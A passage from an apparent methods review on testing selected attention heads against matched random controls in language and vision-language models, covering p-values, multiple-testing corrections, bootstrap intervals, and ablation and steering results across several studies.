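$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the selected set itself. Without them, a selected set that beat all ten draws would have a p-value of zero, as if chance could never produce such a result. A tie counts against the selected set. On Ultravox, the 29 heads that scored 0.383 did worse than one of five draws and tied with another, so $p = 3/6 = 0.5$. The formula is only approximate when the pool excludes the selected heads.

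Treating a distance of 3.3 standard deviations as much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.09 requires an assumption about how the scores of random sets are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution, only about four in 10,000 would lie that far above the mean. But a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put 13% of the scores below zero, and an accuracy can't be negative. The standard deviation is also uncertain, because it comes from only ten scores. Using a t-distribution to account for that uncertainty raises the probability to roughly 0.006, but this still assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

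Cantelli's inequality states that, whatever a distribution's shape, at most a share $1/(1+k^2)$ of it can lie $k$ or more standard deviations above its mean. For $k = 3.3$ this is 0.08, almost the same as the rank p-value. If 3.3 standard deviations seems like stronger evidence than the rank p-value, nearly all of the difference therefore comes from an assumption about the distribution's shape.

The shape of the random-set distribution matters in steering experiments, because most random sets may fail while a few work very well. Suppose one in 20 random sets of 100 heads steers as well as the selected set. Ten draws would include no such set 60% of the time, and the random scores would then all look safely below the selected set's.

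However, the rank p-value also leaves out useful information, because it doesn't reflect the size of the lead. It would still be 1/11 if the selected set had scored 0.664, just ahead of the best draw. The actual lead is 0.327, which makes it much less likely that the selected set is an ordinary one, although we can't calculate how much less likely without making assumptions. The most informative report gives the distance, the rank p-value and all ten scores, which Das lists in an appendix.

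### What a given number of draws can show

If no random set scores as high as the selected set, $b$ is zero and the p-value is $1/(R+1)$, the smallest the experiment can produce however strong the effect. With a single draw, this floor is 0.5, because one random set beats another half of the time.

Das used three draws from the selected hundred to test whether sharing heads with the text model matters. A set no different from these draws would fall above or below all three half the time. This happened in three of Das's six comparisons, the number expected by chance.

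The table gives the floor for several numbers of draws $R$. It also gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all random sets that match the selected set, for the case where none of the drawn sets do. This limit is the share $q$ for which $(1-q)^R = 0.05$.

| Draws | Smallest possible p-value | Share of random sets that could still match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
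| 10 | 0.091 | 26% |
| 19 | 0.050 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.3% |

A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random draws, and with exactly 19 the selected set must beat all of them. Suppose 2% of all possible random sets score higher than the selected set. The selected set would then beat all 19 draws with probability 0.68, so about a third of such experiments would miss the 0.05 threshold. With 99 draws, the p-value is still 0.05 or less if up to four draws score higher, and under the same assumption four or fewer would do so 95% of the time.

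Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) have already used random sets as a reference distribution, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested proposed circuits, which are parts of a model thought to perform a task, by ranking each one among many randomly drawn circuits. The rank p-value applies the same comparison to a head set.

A small p-value does not show how large the effect is. In a further necessity test with 100 draws per set, one of Kadir and Sonntag's selected sets scored 0.381 and another 0.001. Each scored higher than all of its random sets, so both have a p-value of 0.010. The random sets scored so close to zero that even a negligible effect ranked first.

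### Testing several selected sets at once

Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 selected sets. If none were special, each would have about a 5% chance of passing at the 0.05 level, and the chance that at least one passes could approach 46%. Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/12$, the next with $0.05/11$, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

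The smallest p-value must therefore be at most $0.05/12 = 0.0042$, or nothing passes. Even a selected set that beats every random set can only reach this level if

$$\frac{1}{R+1} \le \frac{0.05}{12}$$

and so $R \ge 239$. For $m$ tests at level $\alpha$, the minimum is $m/\alpha - 1$, rounded up if necessary.

With their original 20 draws, Kadir and Sonntag could not have passed the correction however large the effect, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/21, becomes 0.57 when multiplied by 12. They therefore took 250 draws for the two sets they had ranked by attention from the tokens of a question describing an object. In the masking test both sets beat all 250 draws, which gives a corrected p-value of 12/251, or 0.048. If one of the random sets had scored as high as the selected set, the corrected value would have been 0.096, too high to pass. Allowing for one such set requires at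 least 479 draws.

The other ten sets stayed at 20 draws, too few for any of them to pass after correction. Kadir and Sonntag correctly conclude that only the two rerun sets are individually above random controls after correction, but the other ten sets' failure is no evidence against them. Their further test with 100 draws per set has the same limitation, since its smallest possible p-value, multiplied by 12, is 0.12.

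An experimenter who can't run hundreds of draws for every set can choose one main comparison in advance, which removes the need for a correction. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. Under the usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold rises with the number of small p-values. In the masking test, seven of the 12 sets beat all 20 draws. If each of those seven had beaten 34 out of 34 draws, all seven would have passed at a false discovery rate of 5%.

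### Variation between draws and between items

A control score can change for two reasons: the experimenter might have drawn other heads, or might have used other test items. Write $Y_{ri}$ for the score of random set $r$ on item $i$. A simple model splits it into

$$Y_{ri} = \mu + a_r + b_i + e_{ri}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_r$ is how much better set $r$ is than the average random set, $b_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, and $e_{ri}$ covers whatever is peculiar to that set on that item.

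Suppose that $R$ random sets and the selected set all face the same $n$ items. The easiness of the items then cancels in the difference between the selected set's average $\bar S$ and the control average $\bar Y$. If the remaining errors are independent and equally variable for all sets, the variance of this difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S - \bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

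The first term is the between-draw part, and only more draws can reduce it. More items reduce the second term. With one draw and a million items, the second term is nearly zero, but the first is no smaller than it would be with few items.

Researchers usually compute an interval for a difference with the bootstrap, which resamples the items with replacement thousands of times and recomputes the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If every resample uses the same random heads, $a_r$ stays fixed, so the interval reflects only the second term and is too narrow for any claim about random heads in general.

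Practically all the variation among Das's ten draws comes from which heads were in the set. The draws have a standard deviation of 0.22, so their variance is about 0.05. If the 300 trials per draw were independent, item noise would account for about 0.0005 of that, or 1%. The true share may be higher because six trials share each recording, but it would be only about 6% even if each recording counted as a single observation.

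Suppose Das had taken only the second draw, which scored 0.283. An interval that accounts only for variation across items would run from about 0.23 to 0.33, and none of the other nine draws falls inside it. Ten times as many trials would narrow the interval to about 0.27 to 0.30 without bringing it any closer to the score of a typical random set.

Taking more draws with fewer items each can therefore be a better use of a fixed amount of computing. Das's ten draws used 3,000 trials and gave the control average a standard error of 0.07. Fifty draws with ten recordings each would use the same number of trials and could reduce the standard error to as little as 0.03. The gain would be smaller if those ten recordings were unusually easy or hard for every head set.

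Item noise can also be the larger source of uncertainty. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, one of the two rerun sets scored 0.116, which is 17.5 control standard deviations above the control mean. The 95% interval for that score over 400 items runs from 0.078 to 0.155, or roughly 12 to 23 standard deviations above the mean. Because the random sets hardly differed from one another, adding items would have made the estimate of the effect more precise, but adding draws would have helped little.

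### Intervals that include the draws

Das gives no bootstrap interval for any difference between a selected set and a random control, because resampling items would measure the wrong variance. It gives intervals only when both head sets are fixed, as when it compares the selectivity-ranked hundred with the mass-ranked hundred. In that case, resampling items shows how the same two sets would compare on other recordings. Das resamples whole recordings 10,000 times, because the six trials on each recording are related.

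Zhang instead uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the random head sets and the items together. The data come from the training experiment described earlier, in which Zhang trained either the selected heads or one of three layer-matched random sets. Each round draws three times from the three random sets, with repeats allowed, and draws a new list of items. The table gives the selected heads' lead in percentage points, with both kinds of interval.

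| Model | Lead | Items resampled | Items and head sets resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6 | 2.0 to 5.2 | 1.4 to 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.1 | 0.8 to 3.4 | 0.2 to 4.1 |

The hierarchical intervals are 44% and 50% wider, and the one for InternVL3.5-8B barely excludes zero. Some of the extra width may come from differences between training runs, since each random set also had its own run.

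This is better than resampling items alone, but three head sets are very few. The bootstrap can only reuse those sets, and it shrinks the estimated variance of an average of $R$ sets by a factor of $(R-1)/R$, which is two thirds here. Correcting the between-draw part of the variance would widen the InternVL3.5-8B interval to roughly −0.1 to 4.3, which includes zero. The rank p-value also calls for caution, because it can't fall below 0.25 with three draws. When Zhang trained only the heads' queries, the lead on this model was 4.5 points with a hierarchical interval of 2.1 to 7.0, so a similar correction is less likely to make that interval include zero.

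Das's refusal seems right for three to five draws, provided that all the scores are in print. With ten or more, a t-interval over the draws is a simple alternative when between-draw variance dominates. For the ten Ultravox draws, it puts the average of all such random sets between 0.09 and 0.41:

$$0.250 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{0.22}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution for ten observations.

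An interval for the control average can show that the selected set differs from the average random set, but not that it is unusual among random sets. One of Kadir and Sonntag's selected sets had a steering score of 0.173, while its 20 controls averaged −0.086 with an interval from −0.176 to 0.003. The selected set is far above that interval, yet two of the 20 random sets scored at least as high, so the rank p-value is $3/21 = 0.14$. The set steers better than the average random set, but random sets that steer as well are not unusual.

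### Resampling stored single-head effects

Huang's random sets took no extra model runs, because each set's score is the average of its heads' stored single-head effects. With stored effects, one doesn't even need random draws to find the mean and variance of the control distribution. Let the selected set have $K$ heads, $k_\ell$ of them in layer $\ell$, and let $m_\ell$ unselected heads remain there. If their stored effects have a mean $\bar e_\ell$ and a variance $s_\ell^2$ (computed with $m_\ell - 1$ in the denominator), the layer-matched control has

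$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_\ell k_\ell\, \bar e_\ell, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_\ell k_\ell\, s_\ell^2\left(1 - \frac{k_\ell}{m_\ell}\right)$$

The last factor is there because the draw never takes the same head twice.

This procedure tests whether the selected heads matter more than other heads in their layers when the experimenter ablates them one at a time. It doesn't test the effect of ablating all five together, because the effects of separate heads need not add up. To check whether the shortcut is a fair substitute in a particular model, one could ablate a few of the random sets jointly and compare the results with the averages of their stored effects.

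A very small p-value from this shortcut may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Huang selected the five heads with the largest single-head effects in the model. On the data used for selection, every unselected head has a smaller effect, so no random set drawn from them can have a higher average. The rank p-value would be $1/(R+1)$ even if all the effects were noise. Scoring the sets on held-out examples removes this guarantee, but the p-value then mainly shows that the ranking repeats on new data, as Huang's ranking did.

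More resampling can't strengthen that evidence. Scoring all 10,164 possible layer-matched sets would lower the p-value floor to about 0.0001, but it would use the same 144 measurements. When an experimenter steers or ablates whole sets instead, each new draw adds a new measurement of a random set's effect.

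## Results of ablation studies with matched random heads

In the ablation studies covered here, removing the selected heads usually has a larger effect than removing random heads from the same layers, but the difference varies a lot. Removing random heads has almost no effect in some experiments, while in others it causes about three quarters as much loss as removing the selected heads.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

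In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used layer-matched random heads as controls when testing whether in-context learning depends on induction heads. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

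To find these heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens repeated four times. A head's score was its average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of that token. They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), using means from 500 samples of ordinary text. For each condition, they drew three random sets with as many heads in each layer as the top-scoring set.

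Most of the tasks used invented rules and meaningless labels, so the model had to learn from the examples. In the repetition task, for instance, "X H X H" is labelled "Foo" and a random string of four letters is labelled "Bar". The table shows percent accuracy with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model and task | No ablation | Induction heads, 1% | Random heads, 1% | Induction heads, 3% | Random heads, 3% |
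|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

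Accuracy was lower without the induction heads than without the random heads in all 48 comparisons, which cover every task of this kind, both models and both ablation sizes. However, if the same random sets were used for all tasks, the 48 comparisons rest on only 12 random sets. The main results also give only the average for each group of three sets, not how much the sets differed. Still, gaps of 20 points or more are hard to attribute to an unlucky draw when they recur in both models.

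The gap between the head sets also depends on how far accuracy can fall. In Llama's repetition task, the loss from ablating random heads more than doubled, from 5.4 to 11.6 points, when the ablation grew from 1% to 3%. The loss from ablating induction heads grew only from 31.6 to 39.8 points, because accuracy had almost reached the guessing rate.

Results on ordinary language tasks were less uniform. Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples, which is accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, ablating 1% of heads removed 63.8% of this benefit if they were induction heads and 11.8% if they were random. On a hate-speech dataset, Llama showed no such gap between induction and random heads. On a pronoun task in InternLM2-20B, ablating a random 3% of heads reduced the benefit more than ablating induction heads did.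 This was partly because the random ablation raised accuracy without examples, which lowers the difference even if the model uses the examples as well as before.

In a further test on the invented tasks, Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Blocking this attention in 1% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% with full ablation. In InternLM2-20B, accuracy was lower with this attention blocked in 3% of heads (61.2%) than with those heads ablated (72.5%). Blocking may do more harm because a blocked head attends to other tokens and copies the wrong information, whereas a mean-ablated head writes the same average for every input. The experiment did not block the same attention in random heads, so it supports a claim about how induction heads work but not about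 how they compare with other heads.

### Receiver heads in long reasoning

The *Thought Anchors* experiment on receiver heads, whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences, found a much smaller lead. Without ablation, the model solved 64.1% of the mathematics problems. With 128 heads ablated, accuracy did not differ significantly from this baseline for either receiver heads or random ones. The results for larger sets were:

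| Heads ablated | Share of the model | Receiver heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 256 heads ablated, the difference in accuracy between ablating receiver heads and ablating random heads is 3.9 points, and each accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. With 512 heads ablated, the difference is 9.6 points, and a paired test over the 32 problems gives $p = 0.02$. Bogdan and colleagues counted answers that ran past the length limit as wrong. Excluding those answers hardly changed the difference, with accuracy at 29% for receiver heads and 39% for random heads.

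Ablating 512 random heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, or 74% of the 36.4 points lost when receiver heads were ablated. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives the model many chances to correct its errors, so only a large ablation lowers accuracy. If so, this kind of task is awkward for a random-head comparison, because an ablation large enough to have an effect also causes a lot of generic damage.

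The random heads may also have performed some of the same functions as the highest-scoring heads. The 16 highest-scoring heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation among randomly chosen heads was 0.45. The ranking was also only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between heads' scores on one half of the problems and their scores on the other half.

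The paper does not state how many random sets of heads were drawn, which matters for the significance test. The test result implies a standard error of about 3.8 points for the difference, which covers only variation between problems. If all the answers came from a single random set, a standard deviation of about three points between random sets would raise the p-value above 0.05. The result is therefore only suggestive, especially as the control for some late layers was not random.

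### Small sets of heads

Huang's comparison on GPT-2 small is much clearer. On the held-out copying examples, ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm), with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. The average drop was 0.051 nats for 1,000 layer-matched random sets and 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets from any layer. None of these 2,000 sets produced as large a drop as the selected heads, and 95% of them produced a drop below about 0.11 nats. All these figures are averages of single-head ablations.

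Huang left the five selected heads in the any-layer pool, which noticeably raised that control's average effect. The 144 heads average 0.029 nats, so their effects add up to about 4.2 nats, and the selected heads contribute 2.1 of that. The other 139 heads average about 0.015 nats.

In DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads, leaving the selected heads in the pool reverses the order of the two controls. The selected heads scored 0.586, the any-layer sets 0.080 and the layer-matched sets 0.054. Without the selected heads in the pool, the any-layer average would be about 0.042, slightly below the layer-matched one. The higher any-layer score is therefore not evidence that heads in the selected layers matter less than heads elsewhere. The main result is unaffected, and it also held when Huang repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 500 examples. These controls do not show whether the selected heads matter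 more for copying than for other tasks.

Xu ablated small sets of heads together. The clearest result came from a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads, trained on children's stories in which it sometimes had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Xu selected four heads in the lowest layer whose outputs had become much more varied during training. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%. Ablating four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%, and ablating a random set from that layer left it at 83.1%.

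Ablating the four control heads did raise the model's prediction loss on ordinary text, from 1.706 to 1.802. This was almost as much as the rise to 1.823 from ablating the selected heads. The two ablations therefore caused similar general damage, but only the selected heads were needed to recall the code word. Measuring this loss is easy to add to an experiment, and it makes a random control with no effect on the task much more convincing.

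Xu trained the same model again from other random starting weights, and one of these runs shows a limit of layer matching. In that run, the procedure selected four heads in the two highest layers. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 51.8%. But ablating the four lowest-layer heads that Xu had selected in the earlier run lowered accuracy to 25.1%. The selection had missed a set that was just as important, even though ablating the selected heads had a much larger effect than ablating their controls. A layer-matched control can't reveal this, because it never samples from layers in which no head was selected.

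The larger models in Xu's study had low accuracy even before ablation. Pythia 1B made 81 correct predictions out of 2,000 with all heads intact, 5 without its three induction heads, and 88 without the original random set. OLMo 1B made 20 correct predictions intact, 1 without its three induction heads, and 44 without the random ones, so ablating the random heads changed the count more than ablating the induction heads did.

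Xu also ablated eight or nine heads per model that attend to the previous token, and induction accuracy again fell almost to zero. In all three models, the random-head results reported for this ablation are identical to two decimals to those reported for the smaller sets of induction heads. Random sets matched to different numbers of heads in different layers are unlikely to agree this closely, so the control was probably reused. If so, the previous-token heads were compared with random sets that contained fewer heads.

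### Heads that read an image

Kadir and Sonntag's masking test shows how much the result depends on the way the heads were selected. For each of their twelve sets of 100 heads, the table gives the Necessity Contrast Score, roughly the fall in the probability of the right answer when the heads can't read the image. An asterisk marks sets that scored higher than all their layer-matched random sets.

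| Query used for ranking | Attention read from | Ranked on comics | Ranked on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position | Answer tokens | 0.017* | 0.038* |
| Position | Question tokens | 0.043* | 0.036* |
| Object | Last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Object | Answer tokens | 0.030* | 0.010 |
| Object | Question tokens | 0.116* | 0.126* |

Kadir and Sonntag compared each of the two highest-scoring sets with 250 random sets. The random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001, and the selected sets scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above those averages. None of the four sets ranked by attention from the last prompt token, including those found with the gaze score's method, outperformed its controls. On average, the question-token sets scored 0.083 higher than the last-token sets.

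The effect is clear but not very large, so the masked heads are "necessary" only to a degree. Masking the set that scored 0.126 lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, which means the remaining heads were usually enough to answer the question.

A further test suggests why attention from the last token was such a poor guide. Kadir and Sonntag blocked the same set of heads from attending to the image only at certain tokens. Blocking them at the question and the answer options gave a score of 0.140, the same as blocking them at every token. Blocking them only at the last token gave 0.000. In this task, the selected heads seem to move information from the image to the question tokens, and the last token can then get it from there.

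Kadir and Sonntag also varied the number of heads in the two strongest sets:

| Heads masked | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked on comics | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.160 |
| Ranked on photographs | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.145 |

Each of these sets beat all its random sets, whose averages stayed within 0.002 of zero. The scores don't rise steadily with the number of heads, so reporting only the best size would overstate the effect. They jump between 60 and 100 heads in both rows, perhaps because the remaining heads can make up for a small loss but not a large one.

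This also makes it hard to tell which heads within a set matter. Kadir and Sonntag compared pairs of question-token sets, and one pair made up of a question-token set and an answer-token set. They split each pair into the heads found in both sets and the heads found in only one. The shared heads had an effect, and the 9 to 29 others did not. But equally small random subsets of the shared heads also had no detectable effect, so the result may be due to the number of heads rather than which heads they were.

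Because the original masking test removes little generic damage, Kadir and Sonntag also built a stricter version with 120 grids of four photographs. This version hides either the photograph that holds the answer or one of the others from the heads, and the score is the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two cases. This cancels any damage that doesn't depend on which photograph is hidden. Greying out the photographs in the image itself hides them from every head and gives a score of 0.716, so this is about the highest score possible.

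Each of the eight sets from question or answer tokens scored between 0.18 and 0.38 (25% to 53% of that maximum) and beat 100 random sets. The last-token sets scored at most 0.007. The contrast between the last-token sets and the others appeared in two differently built tests, which is good evidence for it. The order among the others is less certain. The set ranked by attention from answer tokens, using photographs and object queries, scored 0.181 on the grids but only 0.010 in the original test, where it lost to one of its random sets.

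The result carried over only partly to other models. Kadir and Sonntag repeated the ranking and the original test on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using photographs and 20 random sets per selected set. Sets from object queries and question tokens again beat all their controls, but their scores were lower, at 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B. With position queries, the question-token sets no longer beat their controls in either model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a last-token set scored 0.024 and beat all its random sets.

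For five more models, Kadir and Sonntag used questions from eight other datasets and drew one random set for each selected set. All 25 sets from question or answer tokens scored higher than their random set, with scores of 0.07 to 0.40 against 0.00 to 0.10. One draw is weak evidence for a single comparison, but the agreement across models is stronger evidence. Even if the five comparisons within a model always came out the same way, the selected heads would score higher in all five models by chance only once in 32 times. The last-token sets scored 0.024 or less in four of the models but 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the random set scored 0.060, so one cannot conclude that heads found from the last token are never needed.

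According to Kadir and Sonntag, other studies of visual heads have used weaker or different controls. The study of visual retrieval heads used masking and a single random set of heads. A study of "CoRe heads" compared the top-ranked heads with lower-ranked ones rather than random ones, which may exaggerate the difference if low-ranked heads matter less than average. A study of heads behind object hallucination in LLaVA, another vision-language model, used random heads matched by layer.

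### What separates clear results from doubtful ones

For several of the experiments, the table gives the loss caused by ablating layer-matched random heads as a share of the loss caused by ablating the selected heads.

| Experiment | Share of the model's heads | Random loss as a share of selected loss | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadir and Sonntag, highest-scoring set | 9% | about 0% | 250 |
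| Xu, 51-million-parameter model | 3% | about 0% | 2 |
| Huang, GPT-2 small | 3% | 12% | 1,000 |
| Crosbie and Shutova, Llama repetition | 1% | 17% | 3 |
| Crosbie and Shutova, Llama repetition | 3% | 29% | 3 |
| Xu, OLMoE 1B-7B | 2% | 73% | 1 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 27% | 74% | Not stated |

Removing fewer heads tends to give a clearer comparison, but the number of heads isn't the only factor. Kadir and Sonntag masked 9% of the heads, and random sets still had almost no effect, probably because the masking blocked only the heads' access to the image and left their other functions intact. An intervention that removes only the connection under study causes less generic damage. The high share for OLMoE comes from a single draw, so it may be weak evidence about random heads in that model.

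If random heads reproduce a large share of the targeted heads' effect, as with the receiver heads, many random draws are essential because a moderate change in the control's score can remove much of the difference between the two effects. The uncertainty across test items matters more when random heads have almost no effect.

In Kadir and Sonntag's size comparison, the smallest photograph-ranked set, with 20 heads, scored 0.015 and beat all 20 random sets, but the 95% interval over the test items runs from −0.011 to 0.041. The random sets barely changed the model's answers, so their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Masking the selected heads changed many individual answers, in both directions, which made their score much noisier. A set with no average effect and the same amount of noise would beat all 20 random sets roughly three times in ten. This doubt does not apply to the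 100-head set from the same ranking, because its score is more than six standard errors above zero.

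## Results of steering studies with matched random heads

In steering experiments, Gandikota and Bau, and separately Das, found that selected heads outperformed random heads by a wider margin than in most of the ablation studies. Kadir and Sonntag found that none of their twelve head sets clearly outperformed random heads. They selected one of those sets with Gandikota and Bau's gaze score and steered it in the same model and with the same bias that Gandikota and Bau used.

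### Steering descriptions of images

Steering the 100 gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B moved the answer to the chosen panel on 83.1% of trials, compared with 14.6% for one random set of heads from layers 20 to 35. Gandikota and Bau tried five wordings of the question. Steering succeeded on 64.7% to 83.1% of trials with the gaze heads and on about 7% to 16% with random heads. Random sets of eight sizes, from 5 to 200 heads, scored between 6.6% and 15.3%. Steering all 1,152 heads made the output incoherent and succeeded on 0.9% of trials.

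The random heads score below the guessing rate of 16.7% partly because of a scoring rule. If the steered answer was nearly the same as the unsteered one, Gandikota and Bau counted it as a miss without consulting the judge. A head set that changed nothing would therefore score zero. An unchanged answer can match at most one of a strip's six panels, so the rule can't have lowered the random heads' score by more than 16.7 percentage points. Without the rule, they would have scored at most 31.3%, and the gaze heads would still lead by more than 50 points.

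Another test switched the target panel every 50 tokens while the model described the whole strip. A judge that didn't know the schedule matched 71.1% of the segments to the scheduled panel under gaze-head steering and 16.4% under random-head steering. With random heads, the model kept almost perfectly to the panels' normal order, so in this test steering them neither redirected nor damaged the description.

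Gaze heads also outperformed random heads on photographs, where Gandikota and Bau steered the heads toward one object and asked for the main object "in this part of the image". Steering succeeded for 76.5% of 23,452 objects with gaze heads and 25.9% with random heads. For large objects, the random heads reached 36.6%, possibly because the model often names the largest object even when steering has no effect.

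Results for other models were more mixed. The table gives success rates in percent on the comic strips, using the number of heads at which each model's gaze heads worked best.

| Model | Heads steered | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
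| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Gandikota and Bau found the best number of heads on the same strips they used for the results in the table, which favours the gaze heads. This matters little for a lead of 50 points or more, but it could account for part of the 8.6-point lead on LLaVA-NeXT. In InternVL3.5-8B, random heads did better than gaze heads at three of the smaller head counts: 10.7% against 9.0% with 10 heads, 29.7% against 14.0% with 25, and 40.7% against 36.0% with 50.

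The low random scores don't all have the same cause either. In Qwen2-VL, steering random heads turned nearly every answer into nonsense. The gaze heads' 66-point lead there shows that they redirect the model without breaking it, but it doesn't show how well other heads would steer if they left the output readable.

### Steering towards one speaker

Das steered the 100 most selective heads in each of three audio models. On separate recordings, Das also steered the top 100 heads from a text-only model, ranked using a written version of the task. The table gives the percentage of trials on which the model described the chosen speaker. All random sets are band-matched, and guessing gives 16.7%.

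| Model | Heads chosen on audio | Two random draws | Heads chosen on text | One random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.3 | 6.0, 15.3 | 95.0 | 12.5 |
| Ultravox | 99.0 | 45.3, 52.7 | 85.0 | 45.0 |
| SALMONN | 90.7 | 17.0, 18.7 | 80.8 | 15.0 |

Random heads steer well in Ultravox, so the selected heads' lead is smallest there. The ten layer-matched draws described earlier are a better baseline for the heads chosen on audio, which beat all ten by more than 30 points.

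Ultravox uses its text model unchanged, so the heads chosen on text are the same in both models. Qwen2-Audio's weights differ from its text model's because its developers trained the language model further, together with the audio encoder. Das ranked heads in a related text model because the exact one isn't available. Heads at the same positions in Qwen2-Audio still steered within a percentage point of those chosen on audio.

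The controls for the text-chosen heads are weaker because they use only one random draw per model and 20 recordings. Das had used those recordings in ranking heads on audio, but not in ranking them on text. The 85.0% result on Ultravox is also higher than the result for any of the twelve random sets of 100 heads that Das tested on other recordings, although Das matched those sets to the layers of the audio-chosen heads.

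Random heads can have some steering effect even when their overall score is close to the guessing rate. In SALMONN, the judge could place only 50% and 59% of the descriptions from the two random draws. About a third of the descriptions it could place described the chosen speaker, which is twice the guessing rate. In Qwen2-Audio, the judge could place nearly 90% of the descriptions, and only 7% and 17% of those described the chosen speaker. SALMONN's random heads seem to steer a little while disrupting many answers, which the overall score doesn't show. The comparison is rough because the descriptions that stayed recognisable may come from recordings that were easier to steer.

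### Steering what heads write

Other studies steer heads by changing their outputs or values instead of their attention. Das describes one that steered the outputs of "audio-specialist heads" to make Qwen2-Audio more accurate on multiple-choice questions. It used the same number of random heads as a control.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads for behaviour that shows up over a whole response, such as writing in verse. They take two prompts that ask for the same content, one in prose and one in verse, and record the model's response to each. They then run the prose prompt but replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt. The head's score is

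$$\log P(\text{verse response}) - \log P(\text{prose response})$$

with that replacement in place. A high score means that this head alone makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. To steer, they change the outputs of the top-scoring heads together, for example by adding the average difference between the outputs on verse and prose prompts.

They tested this on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, and report that heads chosen this way steer better than random heads. The random heads came from the whole model, so some of the advantage may come from choosing the right layers rather than the right heads within them.

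Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied steering strength more thoroughly than most studies do. They compared five ways of choosing heads, one of them random, and combined each with three steering methods, 12 set sizes and ten strengths. Over three tasks and three models, this makes the 16,200 experiments they report, with random heads tested at the same settings as the others. The largest set contained all the heads, so every way of choosing heads should give the same result at that size, which provides a check on the code.

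Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, steer models to obey the system prompt (the operator's instructions) when the user's message contradicts it. Their method, V-Steer, calculates how much each head adds to the logit of the model's first output token by reading each of the two instructions. Suppose token $t$ has attention weight $\alpha_t$ and value $v_t$ in some head with output projection $W_o$, and let $r$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit. The contribution of an instruction $A$ through this head is

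$$\phi_A = \sum_{t \in A} \alpha_t\, r^\top W_o v_t$$

V-Steer selects every head in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's by some margin. In those heads, it increases the values of the system instruction's tokens and shrinks the values of the user instruction's tokens.

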